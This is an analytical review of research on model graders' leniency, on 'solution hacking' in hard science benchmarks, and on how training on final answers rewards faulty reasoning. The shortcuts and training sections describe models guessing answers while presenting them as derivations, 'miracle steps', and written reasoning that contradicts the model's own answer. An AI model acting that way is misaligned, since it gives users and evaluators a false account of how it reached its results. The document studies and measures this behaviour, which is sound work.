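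GPT-5.2 Pro passed 38.0% of the proofs that the experts had failed, the lowest rate of any model tested, while Llama 4 Maverick passed 74.8%. GPT-5.2 Pro's overall pass rate of 74.1% implies that it passed about 91% of the valid proofs. Its approval therefore multiplies the odds that a proof is valid by 0.91/0.38, or 2.4. That is only slightly better than a correct answer to a true-or-false question, which doubles the odds.

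The bias depended on the subject. Llama 4 Maverick's scores in combinatorics were 0.36 too high on a scale from 0 to 1. In complex analysis, DeepSeek-V3's and Grok 4's scores were about 0.15 too low, apparently because the models penalised steps that specialists take for granted. A stricter rubric, which penalised the use of advanced theorems without derivation, made little difference to GPT-5.2 Pro's scores, and their correlation with the experts' scores went from 0.69 to 0.67. The experts had used the milder rubric, so there was no reason to expect the correlation to improve, but a rubric that changes the scores so little is not a promising way to reduce leniency.

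Language models are even worse at marking pupils' work. *RealMath-Eval* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on 224 real answers from high-school exams, giving them a marking scheme for each question. The best model, Qwen 3.5 Plus, gave exactly the expert's mark for 38% of the answers and was at least two marks off for 26%. When a second person marked 50 of the answers, the two people's marks were identical for 82% and never differed by two or more. Gemini 3 Pro matched the expert's mark on 68% of solutions that language models had written to the same questions, compared with 38% of the pupils' answers.

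Mao and colleagues examined the 64 answers by pupils on which Gemini 3 Pro was at least two marks off. The most common problem, in 26 cases, was how severely to treat an error. Often the model gave follow-through credit after a calculation error for reasoning that the pupil hadn't written. Another 20 cases were about rigour, where the model tended to overlook gaps that the examiner had penalised. The rules of school examining depend most on these marks, because the examiner has to separate what the pupil did from what the pupil could have done.

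### Faulty reasoning with the right answer

In *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026) tested whether a right answer makes graders lenient. They took sound solutions to mathematics problems and damaged the reasoning without changing the answer. They removed a necessary fact from the question, shuffled the steps, deleted an essential step, or had a model make the argument circular. Graders marked the results from 0 to 3, and any mark below 3 counted as detecting the flaw.

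All nine models in the study solved at least 94.7% of the original problems. They also recognised at least 90.5% of the sound solutions and at least 97.4% of those with both bad reasoning and a wrong answer. When the reasoning was bad but the answer was right, detection fell to 25% for OpenAI's o1, 52% for GPT-5 and 83% for the best model, Claude Fable 5. The 195 people whom Sun and colleagues tested on the school-level problems solved 81% of them and detected 75% of the flaws.

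In one problem, Jeff has 60 vehicles and twice as many cars as trucks. The circular solution gives the answer as 20 trucks by the "Principle of Quantifiable Equilibrium", on the grounds that no other number would fit the collection. GPT-6 Astra gave it full marks, crediting it with reasoning equivalent to t + 2t = 60, although the solution contains no such equation.

Cases like this were unusual, because the models caught most circular arguments. They missed shuffled and deleted steps far more often, and people did little better than chance at spotting deleted ones. Readers can easily fill in some of the deleted steps, so the low detection rates depend partly on a strict standard for calling a solution faulty.

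Sun and colleagues also checked whether the final answer caused the leniency. They took faulty solutions that four open-weight models had accepted and added 1 to the final answer without changing the reasoning. The models reversed their verdicts in 50% to 87% of cases. Replacing only the models' internal representation of the answer had a similar effect. These reversals confirm that the verdicts depended heavily on the final answer. They don't prove that the models had noticed the original flaw, because a solution with a wrong answer should fail anyway.

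### Machine-checked proof

A theorem prover accepts a formal proof only if every step follows by fixed rules of logic, no matter how persuasive the text is or how familiar the conclusion is. Graders therefore don't have to decide how many points to deduct for a gap.

Arkoudas and Batzoglou use this approach in ProofGrid, a set of tasks in a very small formal language. Their checker accepts minor deviations in notation and reports the first real error, so a failed proof still gives some information about where the solver went wrong. Scores can differ sharply from those based on final answers. On MATH-500, which scores final answers, Gemini 2.5 Pro got 91% and GPT-4.1 got 87.6%, but on one of ProofGrid's basic proof-writing tasks, they got 94% and 35%.

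Arkoudas and Batzoglou also found that models often write proofs with invalid steps that they reject when shown those steps in isolation. Perhaps model graders would also catch more errors if they were shown each step without the rest of the proof or the answer.

ProofGrid's problems are formal from the start. A problem in ordinary language must first be translated, and a theorem prover can't check whether the translation is faithful. In Lean, a widely used prover, subtraction of natural numbers never goes below zero, so 2 − 3 equals 0. If someone translates "find all n with n − 5 = 0" using natural numbers, the solutions are 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 instead of just 5, and Lean would accept a proof of that result.

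In late 2025, Aristotle, a program from the company Harmonic, produced a machine-checked proof for a problem by Paul Erdős. The mathematician Terence Tao explained that Erdős had posed the problem in three papers but left out an important condition in two of them, which made the problem much easier. The formal statement also lacked the condition, so the proof was valid but settled only the easier version.

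Ma and colleagues wrote in 2025 that one reason to mark proofs in ordinary prose is that they are hard to translate into formal language. That reason is now much weaker, because by late 2026 AI systems could formalise very long published proofs. People still have to check that the formal statement and its definitions express the original problem, but these are usually far shorter than the proof.

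## Frontier science questions: answers found by search, guessing or recall

A theorem prover accepts any proof whose steps follow, whichever method the solver used, but examiners often also care about the method. A question about the shape of a hanging elastic rope may be meant to test whether a solver can derive the shape from the law of elasticity. A solver that remembers the shape gives the right answer without showing that it can derive it. In *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) call this "solution hacking" and measure how often language models do it on difficult science questions.

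Many of their questions come from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of 2,500 questions by subject experts. According to *A benchmark of expert level academic questions*, which introduced HLE, each question has an unambiguous, easily verified solution. This helps the grader, but it may also let a solver check its guesses.

### What counts as a shortcut

Each question is meant to test a particular ability, and experts may accept many methods besides the reference solution as using that ability. A solution is a hack if its answer is right but, at an essential step, it replaces the ability with a shortcut that experts would not accept. Ren and colleagues turn this definition into three tests.

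1. The shortcut replaces a step that the question was meant to test. Guessing an incidental value doesn't count.
2. It avoids the ability in question instead of using it in an unfamiliar way.
3. The reasoning doesn't establish the answer. At most, it shows that a candidate fits some of the conditions.

Trying a candidate answer and checking it against the data can be acceptable in one solution and a hack in another. Asked to identify a thallium salt that was 81% metal by mass, one model remembered thallium sulfate and checked that it fit. This was a hack because the model never calculated the figures for the carbonate (87%) or the nitrate (77%). In a similar question, a model also tried a candidate metal, iron, but this was acceptable because it had first derived an equation from the data that it could use to exclude other metals.

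The study sorts shortcuts into five categories and a remainder. The figures are percentages of the flagged solutions in each subject.

| Shortcut | What the solver does | Mathematics | Physics | Chemistry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical search | Closes in on a value by repeated calculation | 9.1 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Enumeration | Tries candidates, often stopping at the first that fits | 7.2 | 0.7 | 4.3 |
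| Pattern guessing | Extends a few cases to a general rule | 8.4 | 2.2 | 0.7 |
| Formula guessing | Recalls or supposes a formula, then checks or fits it | 44.0 | 65.5 | 18.8 |
| Answer guessing | Proposes a plausible answer and checks that it fits | 24.7 | 11.5 | 60.1 |
| Other | For example, drops a condition and solves an easier problem | 6.7 | 18.7 | 14.5 |

These shares are rough. When an expert and an early version of the detector both flagged a solution, they chose the same category only 48% of the time.

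In one example of pattern guessing, a model had to find a formula for a sequence that begins 1, 3, 4, 6, 8, 9 and has 16 as its tenth term. It guessed that the nth term is n times the golden ratio (about 1.618), rounded down. The terms the model had seen also fit a formula that multiplies by 1.6 instead. The two formulas agree for the first twelve terms and differ at the thirteenth, where the golden ratio gives 21 and 1.6 gives 20.

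### Experts, a panel of models and an adjusted score

Eleven models produced 3,528 solutions, about 320 per model, to competition problems and HLE questions in mathematics, physics and chemistry. Ren and colleagues prompted the models for full reasoning and didn't mention shortcuts. For comparison, they also collected 603 solutions to easy textbook problems.

The grader counted a numerical answer as correct if it was within 5% of the reference, so a rough numerical search could earn full credit. The grader's instructions give 981 and 979 as an example of a match, although in a counting problem one of them would be wrong.

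Experts with doctorates in the three subjects labelled 300 of the solutions, one expert per solution. The researchers used 180 of the labels to develop a detector and kept 120 for testing it. The final detector is a panel of three models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2, which read the question and the solution but not the reference answer. The panel normally flags a solution if at least two models vote to flag it. No model judges its own work, so when a panel member wrote the solution, both of the other models must agree.

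The panel agreed with the experts on 75.4% of the labelled solutions. A detector that marked every solution clean would have agreed with them on about 65%. Since only one expert read each solution, we don't know how often two experts would have agreed.

Derivation-adjusted accuracy (DAA) is the share of all solutions that have the right answer and no flag:

DAA = accuracy × (1 − share of correct answers flagged).

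GPT-5.5 got 48.1% of the answers right, and the panel flagged 21.0% of those, so its DAA is 0.481 × 0.79, or 38.0%.

### How often models took shortcuts

The panel flagged 2.2% of solutions to easy problems, 28.3% for competition problems and 37.4% for HLE questions. These figures include solutions with wrong answers, even though a hack by definition has the right answer. Part of the increase also comes from the choice of models, since strong models solved the easy problems, while the harder sets include solutions by much weaker ones. With only the strongest version from each model family, the figures are 2.2%, 16.1% and 26.3%.

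The table shows eight of the eleven models on the competition and HLE questions together, in percent.

| Model | Accuracy | DAA | All solutions flagged | Correct answers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 48.1 | 38.0 | 22.0 | 21.0 |
| Kimi-K3 | 46.9 | 41.7 | 12.3 | 11.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.0 | 40.4 | 14.1 | 8.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 42.0 | 33.1 | 20.9 | 21.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.0 | 26.0 | 38.2 | 23.7 |
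| GPT-5.2 | 19.6 | 15.8 | 35.7 | 19.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 15.5 | 11.0 | 50.3 | 28.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 10.1 | 5.7 | 60.4 | 44.1 |

Ren and colleagues conclude that the share of correct answers affected grows steeply as models get weaker. The two weakest models have the highest shares, but there is no clear trend among the others. GPT-5.2 is less than half as accurate as GPT-5.5, yet its share is slightly lower. GPT-4.1's share of 44.1% is based on only about 32 correct answers, so its margin of error is about 17 points. The rule for panel members lowers Gemini's share, which is 8.2%, because two judges out of two agree less often than two out of three.

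That rule also favors Opus 4.7 in comparisons with Opus 4.8, which isn't on the panel. When a single outside judge read both models' solutions to a shared set of problems, it flagged 20.4% of Opus 4.7's and 35.2% of Opus 4.8's, so the newer model does seem to take more shortcuts. In the GPT and Gemini families, newer versions took fewer.

Only 7% of GPT-4.1's solutions flagged for shortcuts had the right answer. For Opus 4.7 the figure was 43%, about the same as the 42% for its unflagged solutions, many of which contained ordinary mistakes. A correct answer from Opus 4.7 was therefore no evidence that it had avoided a shortcut.

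The type of answer also seems to matter. The panel flagged 42% of solutions to HLE's mathematics questions but only 16% on PHYBench, where the answers are formulas and therefore harder to guess. Ren and colleagues suggest that answer type explains the difference, but they don't claim to have proven it.

### Are these rates lower bounds?

On the labelled solutions, the panel found 63 of the 103 shortcuts that experts identified (61%) and wrongly flagged 32 of the 190 clean solutions (17%). Because its 40 misses outnumbered its 32 false alarms, Ren and colleagues call all their rates lower bounds.

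Which error is more common depends on how many shortcuts there are to find. If the true share is θ and the panel's error rates are the same everywhere, it flags a share of

0.61θ + 0.17(1 − θ).

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show that a judge of this kind overcounts when the true share is below a threshold and undercounts when it is above. Here the threshold is 0.17/(0.17 + 0.39), or about 30%. The labelled sample contained 35% shortcuts, just above the threshold, so misses outnumbered false alarms. If the true share were 10%, the panel would flag 21%.

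Solving for θ gives a correction that researchers also use for imperfect medical tests:

θ = (share flagged − 0.17) / (0.61 − 0.17).

It lowers the competition figure slightly, from 28.3% to 26%, and raises the HLE figure from 37.4% to 46%. But it puts GPT-4.1 at almost 100% and Kimi-K3 below zero, which suggests that the error rates differ between models. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that using one set of error rates for several models assumes that the judge behaves the same way on all of them. In this study, the experts had labelled solutions by only three of the eleven models.

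The panel's error rates also vary with difficulty. It flagged only 2.2% of the solutions to easy problems, so it cannot have wrongly flagged 17% of clean solutions at every level of difficulty. One reason may be that judges mistake some honest errors for fabrications, and models make few errors on easy problems.

The choice of the 300 labelled solutions also distorts the error rates. To get enough shortcuts, the researchers drew the sample using the verdicts of their early detector, which had flagged 107 of the solutions (36%) and passed 193. Among all solutions by the same three models, about 22% were flagged. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) warns that error rates from a sample drawn differently from the main data can misstate both the bias and its correction.

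We can undo this effect for the early detector. In the sample, it found 63% of the shortcuts and wrongly flagged 21% of the clean solutions, so its threshold was 36%. If we give flagged solutions their normal weight of 22%, it finds only 46% and wrongly flags 12%, and the threshold falls to about 18%. The panel's threshold of 30% is probably too high for the same reason.

Ren and colleagues also made an estimate that avoids the problem. They combined the share of flagged solutions that experts confirmed with the share of unflagged solutions in which experts found a shortcut, weighting each by how common flagged and unflagged solutions were in the full set. By this estimate, about 37% of the three models' mathematics solutions contain shortcuts, compared with 22% in physics and 38% in chemistry. The panel's figures for the same models average 31%, 13% and 25%.

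So the panel probably undercounts on hard problems for those three models taken together. The evidence doesn't cover the other eight models, the easy problems, or the shares of correct answers affected. The paper gives no separate error rates for correct answers, so Gemini's 8.2% could be too high or too low.

### Telling models not to take shortcuts

The researchers then gave each of the three panel models 336 of the hard problems, with four instructions against shortcuts. All four instructions let a model abstain if it couldn't solve the problem rigorously. The ban list named the forbidden shortcuts. The necessity version required a proof that no other answer was possible. The guardrail version explained the grading and allowed complete enumeration where that was the intended method. The pre-commitment version, the strictest, required the model to state its method first, mark each key step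 as derived or guessed, and abstain if any key step was a guess. The results are in percent.

| Instruction | Accuracy | DAA | Solutions flagged | Abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.5 | 34.7 | 22.3 | 0.0 |
| Ban list | 38.3 | 34.8 | 10.5 | 13.2 |
| Necessity | 37.6 | 34.1 | 9.6 | 16.5 |
| Guardrail | 39.8 | 35.1 | 12.6 | 13.1 |
| Pre-commitment | 33.3 | 31.3 | 6.9 | 22.5 |

Ren and colleagues reason that if models could have derived the answers they reached by shortcuts, forbidding shortcuts should have raised DAA. DAA barely changed under the first three instructions and fell under the fourth, so they conclude that much of the lost score never reflected real ability.

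Pre-commitment lowered accuracy by 8.2 points, of which 4.8 came from flagged answers and 3.4 from answers that would have counted as clean. Opus 4.7 was affected most, with its DAA falling from 41.2% to 33.0%. A strict instruction evidently makes some models give up on problems they can solve. On competition mathematics, the necessity version raised DAA from 51.9% to 56.2%, so there, at least, models had taken some shortcuts where they could have produced derivations.

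Under pre-commitment, wrong answers fell from 58.5% of the total to 44.2%, a benefit of the abstentions that doesn't depend on the panel's judgement. Some of this drop may come from being allowed to abstain, an option the standard prompt didn't offer. A fairer comparison would add that option to the standard prompt and change nothing else.

The fall in flagged solutions is harder to interpret. The instructions and the panel both draw on the same expert labels, and a model told what graders object to may present a guess more formally, which can mislead model judges. One solution stated that an exhaustive check had shown a number to be prime, although it equals 23² × 1,867. The early detector accepted the claim, but the expert caught the error by doing the arithmetic. Experts would have to read solutions written under the new instructions to find out how much of the fall is real.

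### Six primes and a proof

One of the study's main examples of a hack doesn't fit the study's own definition. The question asks for the six consecutive primes whose product is a given 32-digit number. The model took the sixth root, about 200,162, and tested the odd numbers from 200,130 to 200,200 for primality. It then multiplied runs of six consecutive primes until the product matched. Ren and colleagues class this as a hack because the model used a numerical search instead of the intended number theory and checked only that the product was right.

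But that check is enough to prove the answer, because a whole number can be written as a product of primes in only one way, apart from their order. No other six primes can give the same product. For example, to find three consecutive primes whose product is 1,001, we can take the cube root, which is just over 10, and try primes near it. Since 7 × 11 × 13 = 1,001, no other three primes will work. The choice of where to search is also justified, since the sixth root of a product of six numbers always lies between the smallest and the largest. The model's solution therefore does not meet the third test for a hack, because its reasoning establishes the answer.

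In another of the study's cases, a model had to find the longest round trip through 1,038 equally spaced points on a circle. It gave the maximum for 2m points as 2m² − 2m + 2 without proof, checked the formula for 4, 6 and 8 points, and substituted m = 519. The model's reasoning doesn't rule out other formulas, such as the same one with (m − 2)(m − 3)(m − 4) added, which also fits all three cases but gives a different answer for 1,038 points.

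The round-trip answer is unjustified, meaning the solution doesn't show that it's right. The six primes are a justified answer reached by an unintended method. Neither answer gets credit under DAA.

Most flagged answers are probably unjustified, and the objection about the primes probably applies to only a minority. Ren and colleagues ran a separate checker, which looks for faulty steps and ignores strategy, on 109 flagged solutions with correct answers. It found no fault in 14.7% of them, and these are the most likely to be valid solutions by an unintended method. The checker isn't very reliable, though, since it also found faults in 53% of 117 clean solutions. A similar share of flagged solutions, about 11% across the three subjects, used numerical search or enumeration, where a final check can most easily show that the answer is right.

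### When the method matters

Someone who needs the six primes has no reason to care how the model found them, as long as something confirms that they are correct. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* describes a set of unsolved problems whose answers a program can check. The designers chose problems for which brute-force search should be infeasible, but a lucky guess would be as good as a derivation because the program can confirm it. For the round trip, there is no quick way to check that a proposed maximum is the maximum, so the user needs the proof.

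The intended method matters when a benchmark is supposed to measure a particular skill. Epoch AI's *Evaluating Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's math capabilities* discusses a competition problem in which the parabola y = x² − 4 is rotated by 60° about the origin, and the solver must find where the curve and its image meet in the fourth quadrant. Most models write out the equation of the rotated curve and solve

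3x⁴ + 2√3x³ − 25x² − 6√3x + 40 = 0.

This solution is valid but laborious. Because the parabola is symmetric about the y-axis, rotating it by 60° has the same effect as reflecting it in the line y = −√3x. Reflection doesn't move points on that line, so the required point is where the parabola crosses the line, and the solver only needs to solve x² + √3x − 4 = 0. Both solutions show that the solver can find the point, but only the one using the reflection shows that it noticed the symmetry.

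A benchmark can hold solvers to an intended method only if it specifies what it is testing, and many don't. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) cites a review of 445 language-model benchmarks in which more than half gave no definition of what they measured or relied on a contested one. Scale AI, which created HLE with the Center for AI Safety, describes it as a test of both depth of reasoning and breadth of knowledge. On a knowledge question, recalling the answer is the intended method. When Ren and colleagues tried an early version of their audit on such questions, it flagged 75.5% of the solutions, and they advise against using the audit on knowledge questions.

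Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares models, now uses a newer, refined version of HLE with 1,000 questions, half on reasoning and half on knowledge. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra both score 78% on the reasoning half, but 58% and 50% on the knowledge half. DAA would make sense only for the reasoning half.

In Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a test of research-level mathematics, models can run programs while they work and are graded only on their final answers. A model that finds a number by computer search is following the rules, but its score is then weaker evidence of its ability to prove things.

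Many people also use benchmarks to predict how well a model will do on other problems. An unintended method doesn't harm that prediction if it works on those problems too. The search for six consecutive primes also works for much larger numbers, but it would fail if the six primes were far apart. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) distinguishes between whether a score captures the ability it is claimed to measure and whether it correlates with some outside criterion. Prediction depends on the correlation, which one could test by comparing how well accuracy and DAA on one set of problems predict success on another. Ren and colleagues don't make that comparison.

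## What training on final answers does to the reasoning

A model may learn shortcuts in training, because developers use final answers to reward models as well as to score them. In reinforcement learning on final answers, a model attempts each training problem several times and a program checks the answers. The training algorithm then makes the attempts with correct answers more likely, including all the reasoning in them. This kind of reward is called an outcome reward, as opposed to a process reward, which depends on the reasoning steps.

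### How a lucky derivation earns a reward

If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the average reward is the model's final-answer accuracy. If a share p of derivations are valid and an invalid one has a chance g of reaching the right answer, this accuracy equals p + (1 − p)g. *Beyond Correctness* (Ye, Yu and colleagues, 2025) gives the same formula and points out that the second term rewards lucky successes.

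In one example, four coins should weigh 1, 2, 3 and 5 grams, but one is counterfeit and has a different weight. The problem asks how many weighings on a balance it takes to find it. The model weighed the 1 and the 2 against the 3 and the 5, which would be uneven even if every coin were genuine, at 3 grams against 8. It still concluded, correctly, that two weighings are enough, and earned the full reward. A valid solution starts by weighing the 2 and the 3 against the 5. If they balance, the 1 is counterfeit. If not, weighing the 1 and the 2 against the 3 identifies the counterfeit. One weighing can't be enough, because it has only three possible outcomes and there are four coins.

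A common training method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), compares several attempts at the same problem. Each attempt gets an advantage

A = (r − μ)/σ,

where r is its reward, μ is the average reward of the group and σ is the standard deviation. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and attempts with a negative one less likely. Suppose that two of eight attempts are valid and right, one is lucky, and five are wrong. Then μ is 0.375, the wrong attempts get −0.77, and the valid and lucky ones all get +1.29.

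Wen and colleagues prove that training on final answers can still improve the reasoning on average. Their theorem assumes that valid derivations reach the right answer more often than invalid ones and that the groups are large. In the first section's hard example, with p = 0.2 and g = 0.15, the average advantage is +1.46 for a valid derivation and −0.36 for an invalid one. The average for invalid derivations is negative because most of them reach a wrong answer, and those penalties outweigh the rewards for lucky right answers.

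But the average covers many ways of going wrong. A shortcut that gives the right answer with probability h has an average advantage of (h − μ)/σ, so training reinforces it whenever h is above the average success rate, μ. In the same example, μ is 0.32, and a shortcut that works half the time gets +0.39. As the model improves, μ rises and the weaker shortcuts lose their advantage. A shortcut that always works, such as a remembered answer or an unproved pattern that happens to be true, keeps its advantage until every attempt at the problem gives the right answer. All the advantages are then zero, and the model learns nothing more from the problem, even if some of the derivations are invalid.

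### The first comparisons

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared feedback on final answers with feedback on reasoning steps, using the school math problems in GSM8K. Feedback on answers alone led to about as many wrong answers as feedback on steps, and it needed far less labelling. But keeping reasoning errors low required feedback on the steps or a learned reward model that imitated it. The best results lowered the rate of wrong answers from a previous best of 16.8% to 12.7%, and the rate of faulty reasoning among right answers from 14.0% to 3.4%.

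In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) trained a process reward model, which scores each step of a solution, on about 800,000 human labels of individual steps. The model then chose among many attempts at each problem from the MATH dataset. Its choices had the right answer 78% of the time, compared with 72% for a model trained on final answers. This made process rewards popular, but the comparison counted right answers, so it doesn't show how many of the chosen solutions were valid.

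### Miracle steps

Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, trained the small model Qwen3-4B-Base on final answers and had four people examine correct answers that it had reached through faulty reasoning. They sorted the faults into six types. The most common, with 34 of the 131 cases, was failing to check a condition, such as dividing by x without ruling out x = 0. Another type, with 21 cases, was what they call a miracle step, where the correct expression appears after reasoning that doesn't lead to it.

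One problem is to find all pairs of functions f and g that satisfy a complicated equation. The model tried two pairs that failed, then wrote down the correct answer, f(n) = n and g(n) = 1. It gave no reason for this choice and checked the equation only for n = 1.

To find out where such answers come from, Mang and colleagues made the model answer without any reasoning and collected its 64 most likely answers. On the four tests they used, this list included the right answer for 33% to 73% of the problems. On the AIME, 64 different random guesses would include it about 6% of the time. The list included the right answer for 83% of problems with miracle steps, compared with 63% for problems with other types of fault. They suspect that the model had memorised some answers before this training began, but acknowledge that the link is only a correlation. For an AIME problem with the answer 809, the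 list also contained 807, 808 and 810, which looks more like rough estimation than memorisation.

They then replaced the answer reward with a rubric reward. For each training problem, Gemini 2.5 Pro listed what a sound solution must establish, whatever method it uses. A small model trained on Gemini's marks scored each solution from 0 to 10, and that score was the reward. These were the results, in percent, with 1,024 attempts per problem on the 2024 AIME.

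| Reward in training | Right answer at least once | Sound solution at least once |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer | 57.9 | 26.7 |
| Rubric | 83.9 | 62.6 |

The share of solved problems without a single sound solution fell from 54% to 25%. Miracle steps fell from 175 to 50. Errors that didn't affect the answer rose from 67 to 118, perhaps because the solutions had become longer and left more room for mistakes.

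Gemini 2.5 Pro helped train the rubric-trained model and also judged which solutions were sound. The researchers compared its verdicts with human ones and found no bias towards the model it had helped train. They admit that it's harder to separate the effect of rewarding steps from the effect of help from a much stronger model. Because the experiment compares two rewards, it shows that rewarding answers leaves many faults that the other reward removes, but not that rewarding answers made the reasoning worse.

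### Better moves, worse analysis

Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning*, compared models before and after training on outcomes. They chose chess because a program can check both the move and the analysis. First they taught two models to write in a fixed format that lists candidate moves, estimates the chance of winning after each, and then picks one. Next they trained the models further with a reward that depended only on the move. Their own method, verifiable process supervision, also rewarded accurate claims in the analysis, which a program checked against a chess engine.

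| Model and training | Best move found (%) | Average error in win rates (points) | Move agrees with the model's own win rates (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, format only | 21.2 | 31.0 | 96.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, moves rewarded | 53.4 | 45.2 | 72.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, moves and claims rewarded | 53.6 | 21.8 | 97.8 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B, format only | 21.5 | 34.6 | 97.8 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B, moves rewarded | 54.1 | 73.2 | 31.2 |
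| R1-Distill-Llama-8B, moves and claims rewarded | 54.5 | 28.6 | 98.5 |

After training on moves alone, the Llama model contradicted its own analysis in more than two thirds of positions. Its win-rate estimates were off by 73 points on average, while writing "50%" every time would give an error of at most 50. The reward for checking claims fixed the analysis without reducing accuracy. This is partly expected, because the evaluation checks much the same claims as the reward. But three language models used as graders also rated the process-trained models' explanations above those of equally accurate models trained on moves from the start.

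The same group repeated the experiment on GSM8K with a much smaller model. Training on answers raised final-answer accuracy from 44.6% to 76.0%, but the share of answers that matched the conclusion of the written reasoning fell from 82.1% to 62.1%. According to the paper's abstract, the arithmetic in the steps also got worse, but the results show a slight improvement, from 63.8% of calculations right to 65.8%. With process supervision, 90.5% of calculations were right.

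### Medical explanations

Training can make a model's answers to medical questions more accurate while making its explanations worse, even when the training does not reward correct answers. In *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning*, Jiang, Peng and colleagues (2026) used distillation, training Qwen3-8B to imitate explanations written by a larger model, DeepSeek-V3.2. They tested it on 1,273 multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Accuracy rose from 72.9% to 76.3% with one answer per question, and from 74.7% to 84.4% with a majority vote over 64 answers.

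A third model, Kimi-K2.6, judged each step separately for factual errors. It found them in 30.6% of the student's steps before distillation and 50.3% afterwards, compared with 17.3% of the teacher's. The error rate also rose, from 22.1% to 37.5%, on the 784 questions that the student got right both times, so wrong answers don't explain the increase.

When Jiang and colleagues tried several other judges and prompts, the increase ranged from 8 to 20 points, so its direction is much better established than its size. A clinical expert who judged 150 steps without knowing their source found errors in 27.4% of the student model's steps before distillation, 40.7% of its steps afterwards, and 2.4% of the teacher's steps. If about 50 steps came from each source, the 13-point increase has a standard error of about 9 points. This result alone could be due to chance, but it agrees with the larger audit.

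The student model had apparently learned the teacher's writing style without all the knowledge behind it. Larger students from the same family showed smaller increases in errors. Mistral-7B, which was much weaker to begin with, made fewer errors after distillation because the training gave it basic competence.

### Training that improved the reasoning

Wen and colleagues reach a more favourable conclusion about answer rewards. They were responding to a puzzle about pass@N, which they write as pass@K. Models do better with one attempt after reinforcement learning, but with enough attempts the original model often catches up or overtakes them. Some researchers had concluded that the training only makes the model more likely to produce solutions it could already reach.

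Wen and colleagues suspected that many of the untrained model's successes were lucky. Their measure, CoT-Pass@K (CoT stands for chain of thought, the written reasoning), requires an attempt with a right answer and sound reasoning. Suppose that G attempts include D that meet both conditions. Then

CoT-Pass@K = 1 − (G − D choose K)/(G choose K),

which is one minus the chance that K attempts drawn from the G include none of those D. Pass@K uses the same formula with the number of right answers in place of D. If 4 of 10 attempts are right but only 1 is also sound, Pass@5 is 98% and CoT-Pass@5 is 50%.

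One study compared Qwen2.5-32B with a version trained on the answers to about 17,000 mathematics problems. On the 2024 and 2025 AIME, the original model caught up with more attempts on Pass@K, which counts a problem as solved if any of K attempts reaches the right answer. The trained model stayed clearly ahead up to 1,024 attempts on CoT-Pass@K, which also requires the reasoning in that attempt to be correct. Its advantage was small on two easier tests, and it had none on a set with many physics problems, which the training hadn't covered.

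A small DeepSeek model judged the reasoning, and it might miss errors more easily in a better-written solution. This is less of a concern than it would be with a process reward, because the judge's verdicts weren't part of the training reward. Wen and colleagues also tested the solutions without judging their steps. They trained fresh copies of the original model on solutions from different stages of the training and measured how many new problems the copies could solve. Copies trained on solutions from later stages solved more. A copy trained on the fully trained model's solutions nearly matched that model's single-attempt accuracy.

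Their results also show a limit to this improvement. After 400 training steps, the model answered most of the training problems correctly nearly every time, but on these problems the median share of correct answers with sound reasoning was only about 70%. When every answer to a problem is correct, all of them earn the same reward, so training no longer favors sound reasoning over unsound reasoning.

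Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) made the most careful check of individual steps in *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?*. They trained Qwen3-4B on artificial logic puzzles. Each puzzle gives facts and rules, such as "if Alice has fur and is a vertebrate, then Alice is a mammal", but with made-up words for the properties. The model must choose the one statement out of four that follows from these facts and rules. The reward depended only on this choice.

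Wang and colleagues then generated 2,000 solutions to new puzzles, of which 1,768 had the right answer, and used a theorem prover to check the claims in those 1,768. Of roughly 89,000 claims, 94.6% followed from the facts of the puzzle. In 89.4% of these solutions, the model's earlier claims were enough to establish its answer. The true share may be higher, because the check could miss valid arguments by elimination.

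A claim can be entailed without following from the step before it, so the 94.6% figure doesn't measure how many steps are valid. With 50 claims per solution, an average of almost three aren't entailed. The researchers don't report the same audit for the model before training, so we can't tell how much of this quality the training produced.

When the same model was trained to imitate correct proofs instead, it wrote slightly cleaner proofs, with 98.2% of its claims entailed, and solved more of the puzzles. But its average on eight tests of mathematics and science fell from 49.4% to 24.1%, whereas training on final answers raised it to 55.7%.

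### Why the results differ

The table puts the main checks side by side, in percent.

| Subject and training | What the check looked for | Checked by | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess (Llama model), moves rewarded | Move agrees with own win rates | program | 97.8 | 31.2 |
| School problems, answers rewarded | Calculations are right | program | 63.8 | 65.8 |
| School problems, answers rewarded | Answer matches own conclusion | program | 82.1 | 62.1 |
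| Medicine, imitation | Steps without factual errors | language model | 69.4 | 49.7 |
| Logic, answers rewarded | Claims are entailed | theorem prover | – | 94.6 |
| Competition mathematics, answers rewarded | Right answers with sound reasoning | language model | – | about 70 |

Unreliable judges can't account for the disagreement, because programs that apply fixed rules found some of the worst results, in chess, and also the best, in logic. The choice of judge and standard does affect the numbers, as the medical audit shows, so ranking the subjects by the last column would be a mistake.

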